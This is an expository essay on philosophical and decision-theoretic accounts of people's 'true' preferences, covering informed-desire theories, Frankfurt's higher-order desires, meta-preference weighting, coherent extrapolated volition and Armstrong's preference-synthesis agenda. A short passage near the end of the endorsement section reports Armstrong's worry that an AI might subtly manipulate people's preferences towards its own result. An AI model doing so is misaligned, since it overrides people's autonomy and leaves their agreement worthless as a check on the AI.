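Informed and ideal theories also require some consistency, such as transitivity, but Fumagalli allows informed preferences to be partly inconsistent and incompletely informed. He rejects actual-preference theories because people's preferences are so often ill-informed, and he calls ideal theories "extreme" and "untenable".

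Railton's A-plus has complete knowledge, so his account belongs with the ideal theories. Harsanyi is harder to classify. Fumagalli cites an earlier Harsanyi essay as an example of an ideal theory, and Harsanyi's definition of informed preferences in terms of "all relevant information" supports that reading. But when Harsanyi discusses addicts, he treats careful consideration of the relevant facts as enough to make a preference informed.

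### Whether anyone could know enough

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick identified the desirable with what a person would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb separately argued in papers that it was hard to see how anyone could have such a forecast of every life open to them. Sobel called the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994).

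One of his examples is a first kiss. You can't learn what your first kiss would be like by reading about kissing, so a fully informed adviser would have to experience every first kiss you might have. But after a few of them, the adviser can no longer experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody.

Rosati applies a similar argument to whole lives. Suppose someone must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain kind of person, and each life would stifle the sensibilities needed to appreciate the other. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains how this differs from choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, where you can taste both and remain the same judge. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that no independent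 personality would be left to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks Rosati shows how puzzling such an adviser would be but does not prove that one is impossible.

Railton had foreseen part of this problem in a footnote. People can often say how someone's desires would change after learning one new thing, as Lonnie's would if he learned what milk would do to him. A large change in belief could be a long series of such small changes, so one might work out the adviser's desires step by step, if the order of the steps makes no difference to the result. Railton called this "a big 'if'". In Sobel's example the order does matter, since only one kiss can come first. Lonnie's case is much easier because he can learn about dehydration and milk in either order and end up wanting the same drink.

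The argument therefore counts only against theories that require complete information. Norlin makes the same point about Rosati's paper. He suggests that she might accept an account that defines full information as everything the person is capable of knowing.

### Whether the informed self is a stranger

Even if a fully informed version of a person could exist, the actual person might not care what that version wanted. Rosati imagines a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her fully informed self must be able to empathise with them to understand how this makes them feel, and might then want her to stop. But if the woman herself has no empathy, she may be unmoved. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to. Loeb also argues that the fully informed self would be so different from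 the actual person that its motives, even those on the person's behalf, could hardly be relevant to what is good for that person.

Railton asks what the adviser would want for the actual person, which removes the crudest form of the problem. The labourer doesn't have to spend his day on theorems just because his informed self would enjoy it. Sobel, though a critic, called this focus on the actual person "a step in the right direction". Railton also thinks that the adviser's view would normally matter to people. If you wonder whether something you want is really good for you, learning that a better-informed you wouldn't want you to want it would usually count against it. He accepts that this may be "merely psychological" and that logic doesn't require it. The claim is easy to believe of Lonnie, who wants to feel better, but harder to believe of the woman without empathy, because her adviser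 has acquired a concern for other people's feelings that she doesn't share.

Shemmer asks what standard the adviser is supposed to use. An informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might simply be unkind. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is meant to define. Railton's wording partly answers this worry, because an adviser who imagines being in Lonnie's position has a selfish reason to advise him well.

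But it doesn't help to ask what the informed self would want if he were about to take the actual self's place in another of Shemmer's examples, where the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The informed self now wants his actual self to convert too, and would want the same if he were about to trade places. Converting would still be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view.

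These objections also apply mainly to ideal theories, because the less a person has to learn, the less the informed self resembles a stranger. Nadia is the same woman with the same tastes after she hears about her friends' plans. Shemmer's convert is an exception, because he could change his mind after learning only a little.

### Why use anything but actual preferences?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch raises a problem that would remain even if the informed self were possible and familiar. People replace a watch's weak battery because they think there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and they would not have this reason to replace the battery. Enoch argues that, similarly, improving desires makes sense if they are a way of finding out what is good for a person. But if desires are what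 make things good for people, it is unclear why better-informed desires should count for more than the ones people have. He suspects that philosophers who idealise are adjusting the theory to get answers they already believe are right.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends the approach that Sobel had criticised fifteen years earlier. He points out that people can design a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best without knowing the answer in advance. They might clean the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure that she is equally hungry each time. These steps improve her knowledge of how each flavour tastes, but her own liking still decides which is best. He argues that information plays the same role in a theory of welfare. Someone with a false picture of a thing in a sense desires the thing as she imagines it, and she needs accurate information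 to desire it as it is.

Enoch also thinks that the natural starting point is what people actually want, because such theories are supposed to connect a person's good with the person. Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse to ask because the answer might give them desires that weren't their own. Harsanyi gives a related reason for caring about the facts, which is that people want real love and success and wouldn't settle for an illusion even if they could never tell the difference.

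This answer seems sound for cases like Ron's, since he wants drug B to cure him and it won't. It is less secure for ideal theories. Sobel says that idealisation loses its rationale to the extent that it can't accurately forecast the options, and he had earlier argued that nobody could have a perfect forecast. He acknowledges that this difficulty remains, but still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible available. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

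He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat someone who admits to revising the ordinary idea of what is good for a person instead of claiming to describe it. According to Sobel, several leading defenders of idealisation, including Railton and Brandt, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

### The case for a less demanding standard

Fumagalli responds by giving up the ideal version. He holds that the arguments of Loeb, Rosati and Sobel don't bear directly on informed theories, which don't require anyone to know everything. Enoch's question is harder to avoid this way. Enoch asks it even of philosophers who count only some of a person's actual desires, so he could certainly ask it of someone who counts only reasonably well-informed ones.

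Another objection to informed theories, discussed in a later section, is that they assume a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. A further objection is that nobody can reconstruct informed preferences from inconsistent choices. Fumagalli replies that inconsistencies are rarely widespread enough to prevent this. If a person makes some intransitive choices, economists can often work from the transitive core of her other choices. If what she would pay for something depends on how the seller presents it, they can at least set an upper and a lower limit. They can also use evidence other than choices, such as factual questions that test whether she understood the options.

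Hausman objects that satisfying a preference does not in itself benefit a person, however well informed the preference is. In his view, preferences are at most evidence of what is good for people, and only when people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. Fumagalli answers that it is hard to check whether preferences are good evidence of welfare without a theory of what welfare is, and that people often don't meet Hausman's conditions.

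His own argument faces a similar difficulty. He defends the requirements of information and consistency partly by saying that satisfying preferences that meet them "tends to" bring people greater benefits. But if welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, it isn't clear what independent benefits he could be comparing them with. Enoch would say that he is treating informed preferences as a guide to benefits that exist independently of them.

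A less demanding standard also has to specify how much information is enough. Fumagalli says this may reasonably vary with the person and the choice, but the amount required can determine which preference counts as true. Suppose the star pianist at concert B has cancelled, which lowers B's score for music from 0.8 to 0.4 and its total to 0.36, just below the 0.40 that A has without Nadia's friends. She prefers A when she is wrong about both facts, B when she has heard only about her friends, and A again when she has also heard about the pianist. If someone told her only about her friends, she would swap her ticket to A for one to B, which she would like less.

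## The view that true preferences are the ones a person endorses

Harsanyi would respect an addict's considered decision to side with the desire to quit or the desire to carry on, but correct information can't explain why taking sides should matter. On a rival view, taking sides is the main test, and a person's true preferences are the ones they endorse, meaning the ones they want to have and act on. Someone who endorses or rejects one of their own preferences has a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or act on.

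### Desires about desires

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not to have some desire a second-order desire. People can want a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better, and still be determined never to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in what he calls second-order volitions, where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

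He illustrates these with addicts who have the same physical addiction and always end up taking the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Both desires are his in a literal sense, but by siding with the desire to refrain, he makes it "more truly his own". When he gives in, he can say that the force that moved him wasn't his.

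The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if his craving faded he would try to restore it. Frankfurt thinks the addict takes the drug freely, although he would crave it whether he wanted to or not. As the philosopher Scanlon puts it, the desire he acts on is only by coincidence one he wants to act on.

Frankfurt also describes an addict who doesn't care which of his desires wins, and calls him a "wanton". He may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants his craving to move him.

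An observer who went only by their choices would conclude that all three addicts prefer to take the drug. More information about the drug needn't change what any of them does. But by the endorsement test, the unwilling addict truly prefers to refrain and the willing addict to take the drug. The test doesn't settle what the wanton truly prefers. Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility, not welfare, so it takes a further argument to show that satisfying endorsed desires is what makes someone's life go well.

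### Ranking the rankings

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey put a similar idea into the language of decision theory in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). In his theory, people rank propositions. "I smoke" is a proposition, and so is "I prefer smoking to abstaining", so a person can rank both kinds. With ≻ for "preferred to", a reluctant smoker's outlook looks like this:

smoking ≻ abstaining

(abstaining ≻ smoking) ≻ (smoking ≻ abstaining)

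The two lines don't contradict each other, because one ranks actions and the other ranks preferences.

Amartya Sen made the related proposal in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people's moral judgments take the form of "rankings of preference rankings". Harsanyi had given each person two rankings, one for personal preferences and one for ethical judgments. As the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, Sen objected that this leaves no basis for choosing when the two conflict.

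The formal idea is simple. Take a set of options, X, and list every possible ranking of X. A meta-ranking is a ranking of the items on that list. Suppose Jack, the smoker who wants to quit, has work to finish tonight and can smoke a cigarette, chew nicotine gum or have nothing. There are six ways to rank these options without ties, and 720 ways to rank the six rankings. Part of Jack's meta-ranking might be:

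| Place | Ranking of the options |
|---|---|
| Highest | Nothing ≻ gum ≻ cigarette |
| Lower | Gum ≻ nothing ≻ cigarette |
| Lower still | Cigarette ≻ gum ≻ nothing |

The bottom row is how his desires rank the options now. The top row is how he would most like to rank them. The middle row shows that he would count a taste for gum as an improvement, even if he can't bring himself to want nothing at all.

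One objection to Jeffrey is that a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences they already have. If "preference" means a ranking with everything taken into account, and Jack prefers to smoke, then he seems to have every reason to welcome a preference that leads him to smoke. The simplest reply is that Jack wants to be rid of a desire, not a preference in this full sense. Harsanyi took this approach. He defined Jack's preference by which of his desires Jack would choose to have satisfied, and this is close to an endorsement test.

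David Lewis, another American philosopher, argued in 1989 that to value something is to have a second-order desire, the desire to desire it. An addict may desire his high without valuing it, because he wishes he didn't desire it. He may also value a sober state of mind that he doesn't yet desire. Lewis then counted something as a value if people would value it after imagining it as fully as they could, so his theory combines endorsement with idealisation. Frankfurt's doctor desires to desire the drug, but only as a means of helping his patients, and he places no value on the drug itself. The account of valuing therefore seems to need a restriction, such as requiring that people want the desire for its own sake.

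### Three rules for settling a conflict

None of this settles how much authority a meta-preference should have when it conflicts with a first-order desire. At least three rules are possible:

- **Veto.** Strike out any desire that the person wants not to be moved by, and let the others decide at their present strength.
- **Strict priority.** Let the desire that the person most wants to be moved by decide, and use the others only to break ties.
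- **Weighting.** Raise or lower the strength of each desire according to the person's meta-preferences, then add up the results.

The rules can give very different results for Jack's evening. Suppose three desires motivate him, and each option satisfies each desire to a degree between 0 and 1. He can't concentrate without nicotine. Gum would help him give up cigarettes but wouldn't free him from nicotine. The numbers are invented.

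| Desire | Present strength | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying the craving | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Finishing his work | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quitting | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Jack most wants to act on his desire to quit, and he wants not to act on his craving. He does not object to his desire to finish his work.

| Rule | Cigarette | Gum | Nothing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
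| Meta-preferences ignored | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.20 | Cigarette |
| Veto on the craving | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.20 | Gum |
| Strict priority for quitting | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | Nothing |
| Weighting, with the craving halved | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.20 | Cigarette |

The veto fits Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who disowns his craving entirely. It works less well for someone who only mildly wishes that a desire mattered less, because it treats faint and passionate wishes alike. Strict priority has the opposite fault of ignoring everything except the favoured desire. Jack would have to give up a whole evening's work for the slightest progress towards quitting, even though he endorses wanting to work.

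Weighting avoids both problems but needs a number that Jack's meta-ranking doesn't supply, because the ranking orders his possible outlooks without measuring how far apart they are. If his wish to be rid of the craving reduced the craving's strength below 0.2, the verdict would change from the cigarette to gum. Reducing it to zero gives the same result as the veto. Even then, the desire to quit would need a strength above 0.75, nearly four times its present level, before having nothing ranked first. Whoever sets these adjustments for Jack therefore has a large influence on what he "truly" prefers.

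### What people would want if they were who they wished to be

Some writers on AI have tried to turn endorsement into a procedure so that a machine would act on what people really want, not only on what they ask for. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

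Knowing more would correct mistakes of fact, such as Ron's about the two drugs, and thinking faster would allow more reflection. Becoming more like the people we wish we were brings in meta-preferences, so Jack's extrapolated self would not have the craving. Yudkowsky also wanted the extrapolation itself to proceed as people would wish.

"Coherent" refers to agreement between people. Yudkowsky meant the AI to act for humanity as a whole, and only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. The extrapolation can also go wrong for one person. Yudkowsky used "spread" for uncertainty about where it would lead, "muddle" for conflicts within the result, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. An AI should be more hesitant to act when any of these is large.

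The proposal describes a goal but gives no method for reaching it, and it shares the difficulties of other theories that require a great deal of idealisation. As with Railton's adviser, the result could depend on the order of the steps. Jack's final wishes might differ depending on whether he learns more before or after becoming the man he now wishes to be.

### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, set out a more detailed procedure in a 2019 research agenda. He wanted to combine the preferences a person holds at roughly one time into a single utility function. He chose a utility function because he thinks it is less likely to drift than an inconsistent set of preferences and easier to apply in new situations.

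Armstrong begins with partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes within their own mental picture of a situation, changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Examples are wishing to be rich and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. Each comparison has a direction (which situation the person thinks is better) and a weight (how strongly they feel about it). Armstrong uses mental comparisons because he and Sören Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't establish what someone prefers. He acknowledges that counting these comparisons as preferences is a choice rather than a discovery.

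People have few such comparisons in mind at any moment. A man writing an essay isn't thinking about his taste in music, although he could answer a question about it at once. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong therefore considers all the brief prompts that someone might meet over a period such as a week. A prompt could be a friend's question, an email or something on television. For each one, he asks what comparison it would bring to mind if it were the first prompt of the period. The person only has to think of the comparison, not give an answer. An AI couldn't try all these prompts on anyone, so it would have to estimate the results.

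The prompts can raise new issues, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. They must be short, because a long argument might change the person's values instead of bringing them out. Armstrong calls this method "the very first tentative step" of coherent extrapolated volition. It concerns what people would think when they first meet a new problem, not what they would think if they were cleverer. He expects many answers to conflict and to vary with the wording of the prompts.

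The AI would then combine the results. It would group similar partial preferences and extend each group to situations the person hasn't considered. It would then put the groups on a common scale, weight them and add them up. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about very strange situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply. He would also correct factual errors. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI would keep the wishes for happiness and respect, but steer them away from the date if that expectation was wrong.

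Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. In a simplified form, the value of an outcome x is:

U(x) = Σ mᵢ × wᵢ × uᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ is how well the outcome satisfies preference i, wᵢ is that preference's original weight, and mᵢ is the adjustment from the person's meta-preferences. Jack's craving is halved, so its m is 0.5. Armstrong rejects strict priority for meta-preferences. He thinks a vague wish to live up to some formal standard needn't override a strong love for a particular person. People can also have meta-preferences about the method itself, such as a philosopher's wish to give more weight to higher-order preferences.

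To prevent loops, each meta-preference can apply only to preferences below it. This excludes some awkward cases, such as the preference that all simple meta-preferences should count for less, which is itself a simple meta-preference. Armstrong does not resolve these cases.

Armstrong aims for an adequate result, not an ideal one. A bigot's utility function will still be bigoted unless the bigotry depends on factual errors or the bigot wants to be rid of it. Armstrong also hopes that the many arbitrary choices along the way won't matter much, but they do in Jack's case, where a small change in one weight decides between gum and a cigarette. He could reply that choosing wrongly between two options with nearly equal totals is a small mistake. But the totals are close only because of the weights, which are in doubt.

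Armstrong found another problem when he ranked the *Star Wars* films. He had no ranking in mind beforehand, so he compared a few films at a time and then tried to make the comparisons consistent. He wanted to avoid circular rankings, to use criteria he could defend in public, and to show that *Revenge of the Sith* wasn't a bad film. These wishes looked like meta-preferences because they affected how he ranked the films. But the wish for defensible criteria was partly subconscious, and the wish to defend *Revenge of the Sith* looked more like an ordinary preference. Armstrong concluded that if the category of meta-preference isn't clear, this part of his agenda needs more work. Any rule that gives meta-preferences special authority has the same problem, because it can't be applied until someone decides which preferences are meta-preferences.

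### Why stop at the second level?

If Jack's desire to smoke needs the approval of a second-order desire, one can ask what approves the second-order desire. Jack might wish that he didn't crave cigarettes, but also wish that he cared less about self-improvement. If the highest level always takes priority, each new level could reverse the verdict. Weighting the levels makes these changes less extreme, because a higher level adjusts the ones below it without replacing them. But there still has to be a reason why the higher level should adjust the lower one and not the other way round.

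Frankfurt saw the problem in 1971. He remarked that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he also thought that stopping need not be arbitrary. When someone identifies decisively with a desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. For example, a man who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has already decided that no further question about his higher-order desires needs an answer.

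Gary Watson, who replied to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975), thought that appealing to a decisive commitment did not help. If the commitment is just a refusal to consider desires of a still higher order, it is as arbitrary as stopping at any other level.

Frankfurt later compared the decision to checking a sum. Someone who has done a calculation twice and got the same answer can reasonably stop, confident that further checks would agree. Similarly, a person can commit to a desire when they believe that more thought wouldn't change their mind. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a sum has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's checking, whereas on Frankfurt's view a desire becomes fully someone's own through their endorsement. There may still be a fact about whether more thought would change Jack's mind, but then his present endorsement is only evidence of what he would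 endorse after more reflection, and that considered preference has the final authority.

In the 1990s Frankfurt proposed a different answer, which he called satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire if they have no inclination to change their psychological state. Because satisfaction is the absence of an attitude, it doesn't need a higher-order attitude to endorse it. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that this ends the regress but argues that satisfaction is too weak to mark someone out as a person. It also looks too weak to identify true preferences, since Jack might be satisfied only because ten failed attempts to quit have made him give up hope of anything else. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, objects that the account still depends on people's attitudes towards their own desires, and offers a more objective test.

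### Whether a higher desire is only another desire

Watson's main objection is that a desire's position in a hierarchy doesn't explain why it should represent what the person really wants. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so to add them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". A person might be a wanton about them and not care which of them wins. This objection holds even if nobody forms desires above the second order.

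He also thinks Frankfurt misdescribes how people decide. They usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to be moved by. If Jack decides that smoking isn't worth it, the reasons that convinced him are also reasons to want to be moved by his desire to abstain. This second-order volition follows from his judgment, so it can't have given the judgment its authority.

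Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may have an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, yet see no good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles that they would say make for a good and defensible life when they are calm and not deceiving themselves. People can reject some of these values on the basis of others, but if they set them all aside at once, they would have no point of view from which to judge.

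The philosopher Michael Bratman accepts that a hierarchy of mere desires isn't enough to settle where a person stands, but thinks another kind of attitude can. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) describes someone who enjoys wine with dinner but also values working afterwards. She has a policy of drinking one glass, because a second would spoil the evening's work. Halfway through dinner, she comes to value a second glass more than refraining, just this once. Bratman asks whether her policy or her present evaluation has what he calls "agential authority", that is, which of them settles where she herself stands.

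His answer builds on a tradition, going back to John Locke, that a person remains the same person over time partly through psychological connections between earlier and later times. Plans and policies create such connections, because someone who forms an intention expects to be the one who carries it out. Valuing something usually means having a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. The drinker's one-glass policy organises her thoughts and actions over many evenings, so it has a better claim to represent her than her sudden enthusiasm for a second glass, which is a commitment for one occasion only.

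Bratman thinks people should normally set aside a policy if they now think another option is better. But the drinker knows she would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. She plans for a future she regards as her own, so she has reason to give weight to how she will see things then.

This is a better answer to Watson than Frankfurt's, because its reason for favouring one attitude doesn't depend on that attitude being at a higher level. It would also support Jack if he had a settled policy of giving his craving no weight. But a review of *Structures of Agency*, a collection of Bratman's essays, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a doubt about how such policies work. Someone who resolves to give no weight to their desire for revenge may still think that revenge would be justified and act on that thought, without considering their desire at all. It isn't clear that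 the policy rules this out, and Watson's point was that people usually deliberate this way.

### Endorsement that comes from upbringing or pressure

People don't choose most of what shapes their standards. Watson gives the example of someone who was brought up to think that divorce is always wrong. They now see no justification for staying married, but they still feel an aversion to divorce. An endorsement test rightly excludes this aversion from their true preferences, because they no longer endorse it.

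This view does worse when the upbringing has also shaped the standpoint from which the person judges. Another of Watson's characters thinks that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and show that he is corrupt. He rejects them completely, so under the veto they would count for nothing in deciding what he truly prefers. Correcting his beliefs might help if his disgust depends on believing in the devil. But a man with the same upbringing and no religious beliefs might also find his desires degrading, and he could say so when calm and with no sign of self-deception. Bratman's emphasis on stable policies doesn't help him either, since the standards people learn as children are often among the most stable they have.

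Pressure from other people can have the same effect. Experimental philosophers have discussed a reversal of the usual addict case, in which Sandra feels an aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it and join her friends, most of whom use the drug. If rejecting a desire makes it less truly one's own, then Sandra's aversion isn't really hers, which is hard to believe. The restriction suggested by the example of Frankfurt's doctor would deal with this version, because Sandra wants to want heroin only as a means of fitting in. It wouldn't help if her friends had brought her to admire the life of a heroin user for its own sake.

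Frankfurt accepts that endorsement can have disreputable origins. He places no restriction on what second-order volitions are based on, and says that people may form them capriciously. He also considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately made an addict. He thinks the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. This is a defensible claim about blame, but it gives much less support to the idea that the addict truly prefers the drug, or that a doctor should help him get it.

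A defender of endorsement can fairly reply that every outlook has causes, including the critic's. If having causes were enough to discredit an endorsement, nobody would have any true preferences. So the critic needs a way to tell education from manipulation. One possible test is whether people would keep their standards if they understood how they had acquired them. This would expose some cases of pressure, but the man who finds his desires degrading might pass the test, because he may know exactly where he learned to think so and be grateful for it.

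This problem arises in practice in Armstrong's agenda. He expects that if an AI told people what they really preferred, nearly all of them would answer "no", because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests involving them in the process to make them more willing to accept the result. He also raises the possibility that, if the result seemed safe, the AI might subtly manipulate their preferences towards it. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that the AI had got their preferences right, since the same methods might have led them to accept something else.

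## The view that values and reasons come before preferences

Watson thought that people deciding what to do usually ask which action is worth taking, and side with one desire or another only as a result. A broader view extends this to preferences in general: people form them by applying their values or reasons to the options. On this view, if a preference doesn't fit the value behind it, the value takes precedence.

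*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) defends a version of this view against the common practice of training AI systems to satisfy human preferences. They argue that a preference only ranks one option above another, and that it is hard to tell how it will carry over to new options without knowing the reasons behind it. Two travellers may both prefer the train to the plane, one because she is afraid of flying and the other because he wants to cut his emissions. If an airline introduced a zero-emission plane, he might switch to flying, but she would still prefer the train.

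Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide a decision into three stages. People first evaluate the options by several standards, such as beauty or helpfulness. They then weigh these evaluations against each other, as far as they can, to form a preference. Finally, they choose an action.

### How reasons produce a ranking

Economists usually treat a person's basic preferences as fixed. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a model of how people form them and why they change. Each option has various properties. A dinner may be cheap, for example, or vegetarian. Only some properties matter to a person at any one time, and Dietrich and List call the set of these the person's motivational state, M. The person also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. To compare two options, she ignores every property outside M and sees which option has the higher-ranked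 combination:

x ≽ y in state M exactly when {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

The symbol ≽ means that she ranks x at least as high as y. Suppose Leila is choosing between three dinners.

| | Creamy pasta | Lentil soup | Grilled fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Yes | No | No |
| Cheap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Healthy | No | Yes | Yes |

Her weighing relation, from best to worst, is:

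{cheap, healthy} > {healthy} > {rich, cheap} > {cheap} > {none of these}

At first Leila cares only whether a dinner is rich and whether it is cheap. The pasta is both, the soup is only cheap, and the fish is neither, so she ranks them in that order. Then she has a bout of gallstones and starts to care about her health as well. The soup now counts as cheap and healthy, the fish as healthy, and the pasta as rich and cheap. Her new ranking is soup, fish, pasta. The ranking changed because one more property began to matter to her. She always knew that the pasta was unhealthy, and her weighing relation is the same as before.

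Harsanyi's attribute model also derives preferences from the properties of options, but in his model preferences usually change because the person corrects a belief. Dietrich and List can explain why a person's preferences change even when that person has no new information.

They show that their model follows from two axioms:

1. If two options have the same properties among those that matter to a person, she is indifferent between them.
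2. If more properties start to matter, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two options stays the same.

The second axiom means that if Leila preferred the pasta to a burger before her illness, and neither is healthy, she must still prefer the pasta afterwards.

The theorem also requires that if two motivational states are possible for a person, then so is the state containing only the properties they share. Given this condition, a person's preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates her rankings in every state.

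To see why the condition is needed, suppose that Leila sometimes cares only about richness and price, and sometimes only about health and price. The soup's only relevant property in the first state is that it is cheap, and the same is true of the pasta in the second. She might prefer the soup to a dinner with none of the three properties in the first state, but prefer that dinner to the pasta in the second. No single weighing relation could produce both preferences, because it would have to rank "cheap" both above and below "none of these". But if she could also be in a state where only price mattered, the axioms would rule this out. She would be indifferent between the soup and the pasta in that state, so she would rank them the same way against the third dinner, and the second axiom would carry the soup's ranking over to the first state and the pasta's to the second.

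The axioms allow properties to interact. Soup and fish are both healthy, so the second axiom doesn't apply to them, and Leila could rank them differently once health matters to her. A stronger axiom would forbid this, but Dietrich and List don't generally defend it, because how much one property matters may depend on which others matter.

Dietrich and List argue that the model makes testable predictions once someone adds an assumption about any of its parts, although it has so many adjustable parts that it may seem able to explain any behaviour. For instance, if at most three properties ever matter to a person at once, she can sort options into at most eight levels, because there are only eight combinations of three properties.

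The model also helps clarify Binmore's claim that the numbers in a game should already include every motive. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Adam and Eve each rank outcomes by adding up the payoffs that matter to them. If only her own payoff matters to Eve, she does better with Hawk whatever Adam does. If both payoffs matter to her, she does better with Dove, which gives a total of 6 rather than Hawk's 5 when Adam plays Dove, and 5 rather than 4 when he plays Hawk. Her ranking changes because different payoffs matter to her, while the rule for adding them up stays the same.

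On this account, the stable fact about a person is her weighing relation. Its stability doesn't by itself give it authority, because the properties that matter to people aren't always the ones that should. A man buying a car may care only about impressing his neighbours, and the model yields a ranking of cars for him just as it does for someone thinking about safety. Dietrich and List leave room for a separate standard that specifies which properties a person ought to consider, but that standard has to come from outside the model.

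### Separating means from ends

Leila presumably wants a cheap dinner so she can spend the money on something else. Cheapness is therefore a reason for her preference but not one of her core values. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed a method for distinguishing the two. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he argues that people should work out their values before they look for options, since options matter only as means to values. For example, people who draft air-quality standards tend to concentrate on parts per million of each pollutant, but the people affected care about their health, the view and their jobs.

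In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which are the ends in a decision, from means objectives, which help achieve those ends. For example, engineers building a pipeline follow safety procedures to ensure sound construction. They want sound construction because it prevents accidents, which kill people and damage the environment. Drawing an arrow from each means to the objective it serves produces a network.

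To find the arrows, an interviewer can keep asking "Why is that important?" until the person says it just is. The blog post *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists this among four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. Another is "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?", which helps separate parts from means. For example, protecting workers' health is part of protecting people's health, not a means to it.

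The method has limits as a way to find core values. Keeney counts revenue as a fundamental objective for the pipeline, but the owners presumably want revenue for what they can do with it. The questions go no further than the decision at hand, so they may stop well short of anything people want for its own sake. People also need prompting, since *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that they often leave out up to half of the objectives they later call important.

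Psychologists have a simple formula for how beliefs about consequences add up to an attitude. In the expectancy-value model, associated especially with Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, a person's attitude to an action is the sum, over its expected consequences, of belief strength times evaluation:

A = Σ bᵢ × eᵢ

Here bᵢ is how strongly the person believes that the action will have consequence i, and eᵢ is how good or bad they think that consequence is. The formula resembles expected utility, but the beliefs needn't add up to 1, because several consequences can happen together.

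Suppose Grace has hurt her back and would rather stay in bed than keep walking. When a friend asks why, she says that rest will heal her back. She wants it healed so that she can garden, and she loves gardening for its own sake. Part of her network is therefore:

stay in bed → back heals → able to garden

She also wants to be comfortable this week. Being able to garden is worth 3 to her and comfort is worth 1. In this invented case, she is wrong about the first arrow, and walking is the better treatment.

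| | Stay in bed | Keep walking | Grace prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With her own beliefs | 0.8 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.3 | 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5 | Bed |
| After her doctor corrects her | 0.5 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.7 | Walking |

The correction reverses her instrumental preference between staying in bed and walking. She still wants her back to heal, because the second arrow was right, and she loves gardening as much as before.

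Keeney warns against scoring means alongside ends, because this counts the same benefit twice. Suppose Grace's neighbour has the same injury and the corrected beliefs, but comfort is worth 2 to him. Bed then scores 3.3 and walking 3.0, so he should stay in bed. If he also gave a healed back a value of 3, in addition to valuing the gardening it makes possible, bed would score 4.8 and walking 5.4, and he would wrongly choose to walk.

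### Plans that express a value

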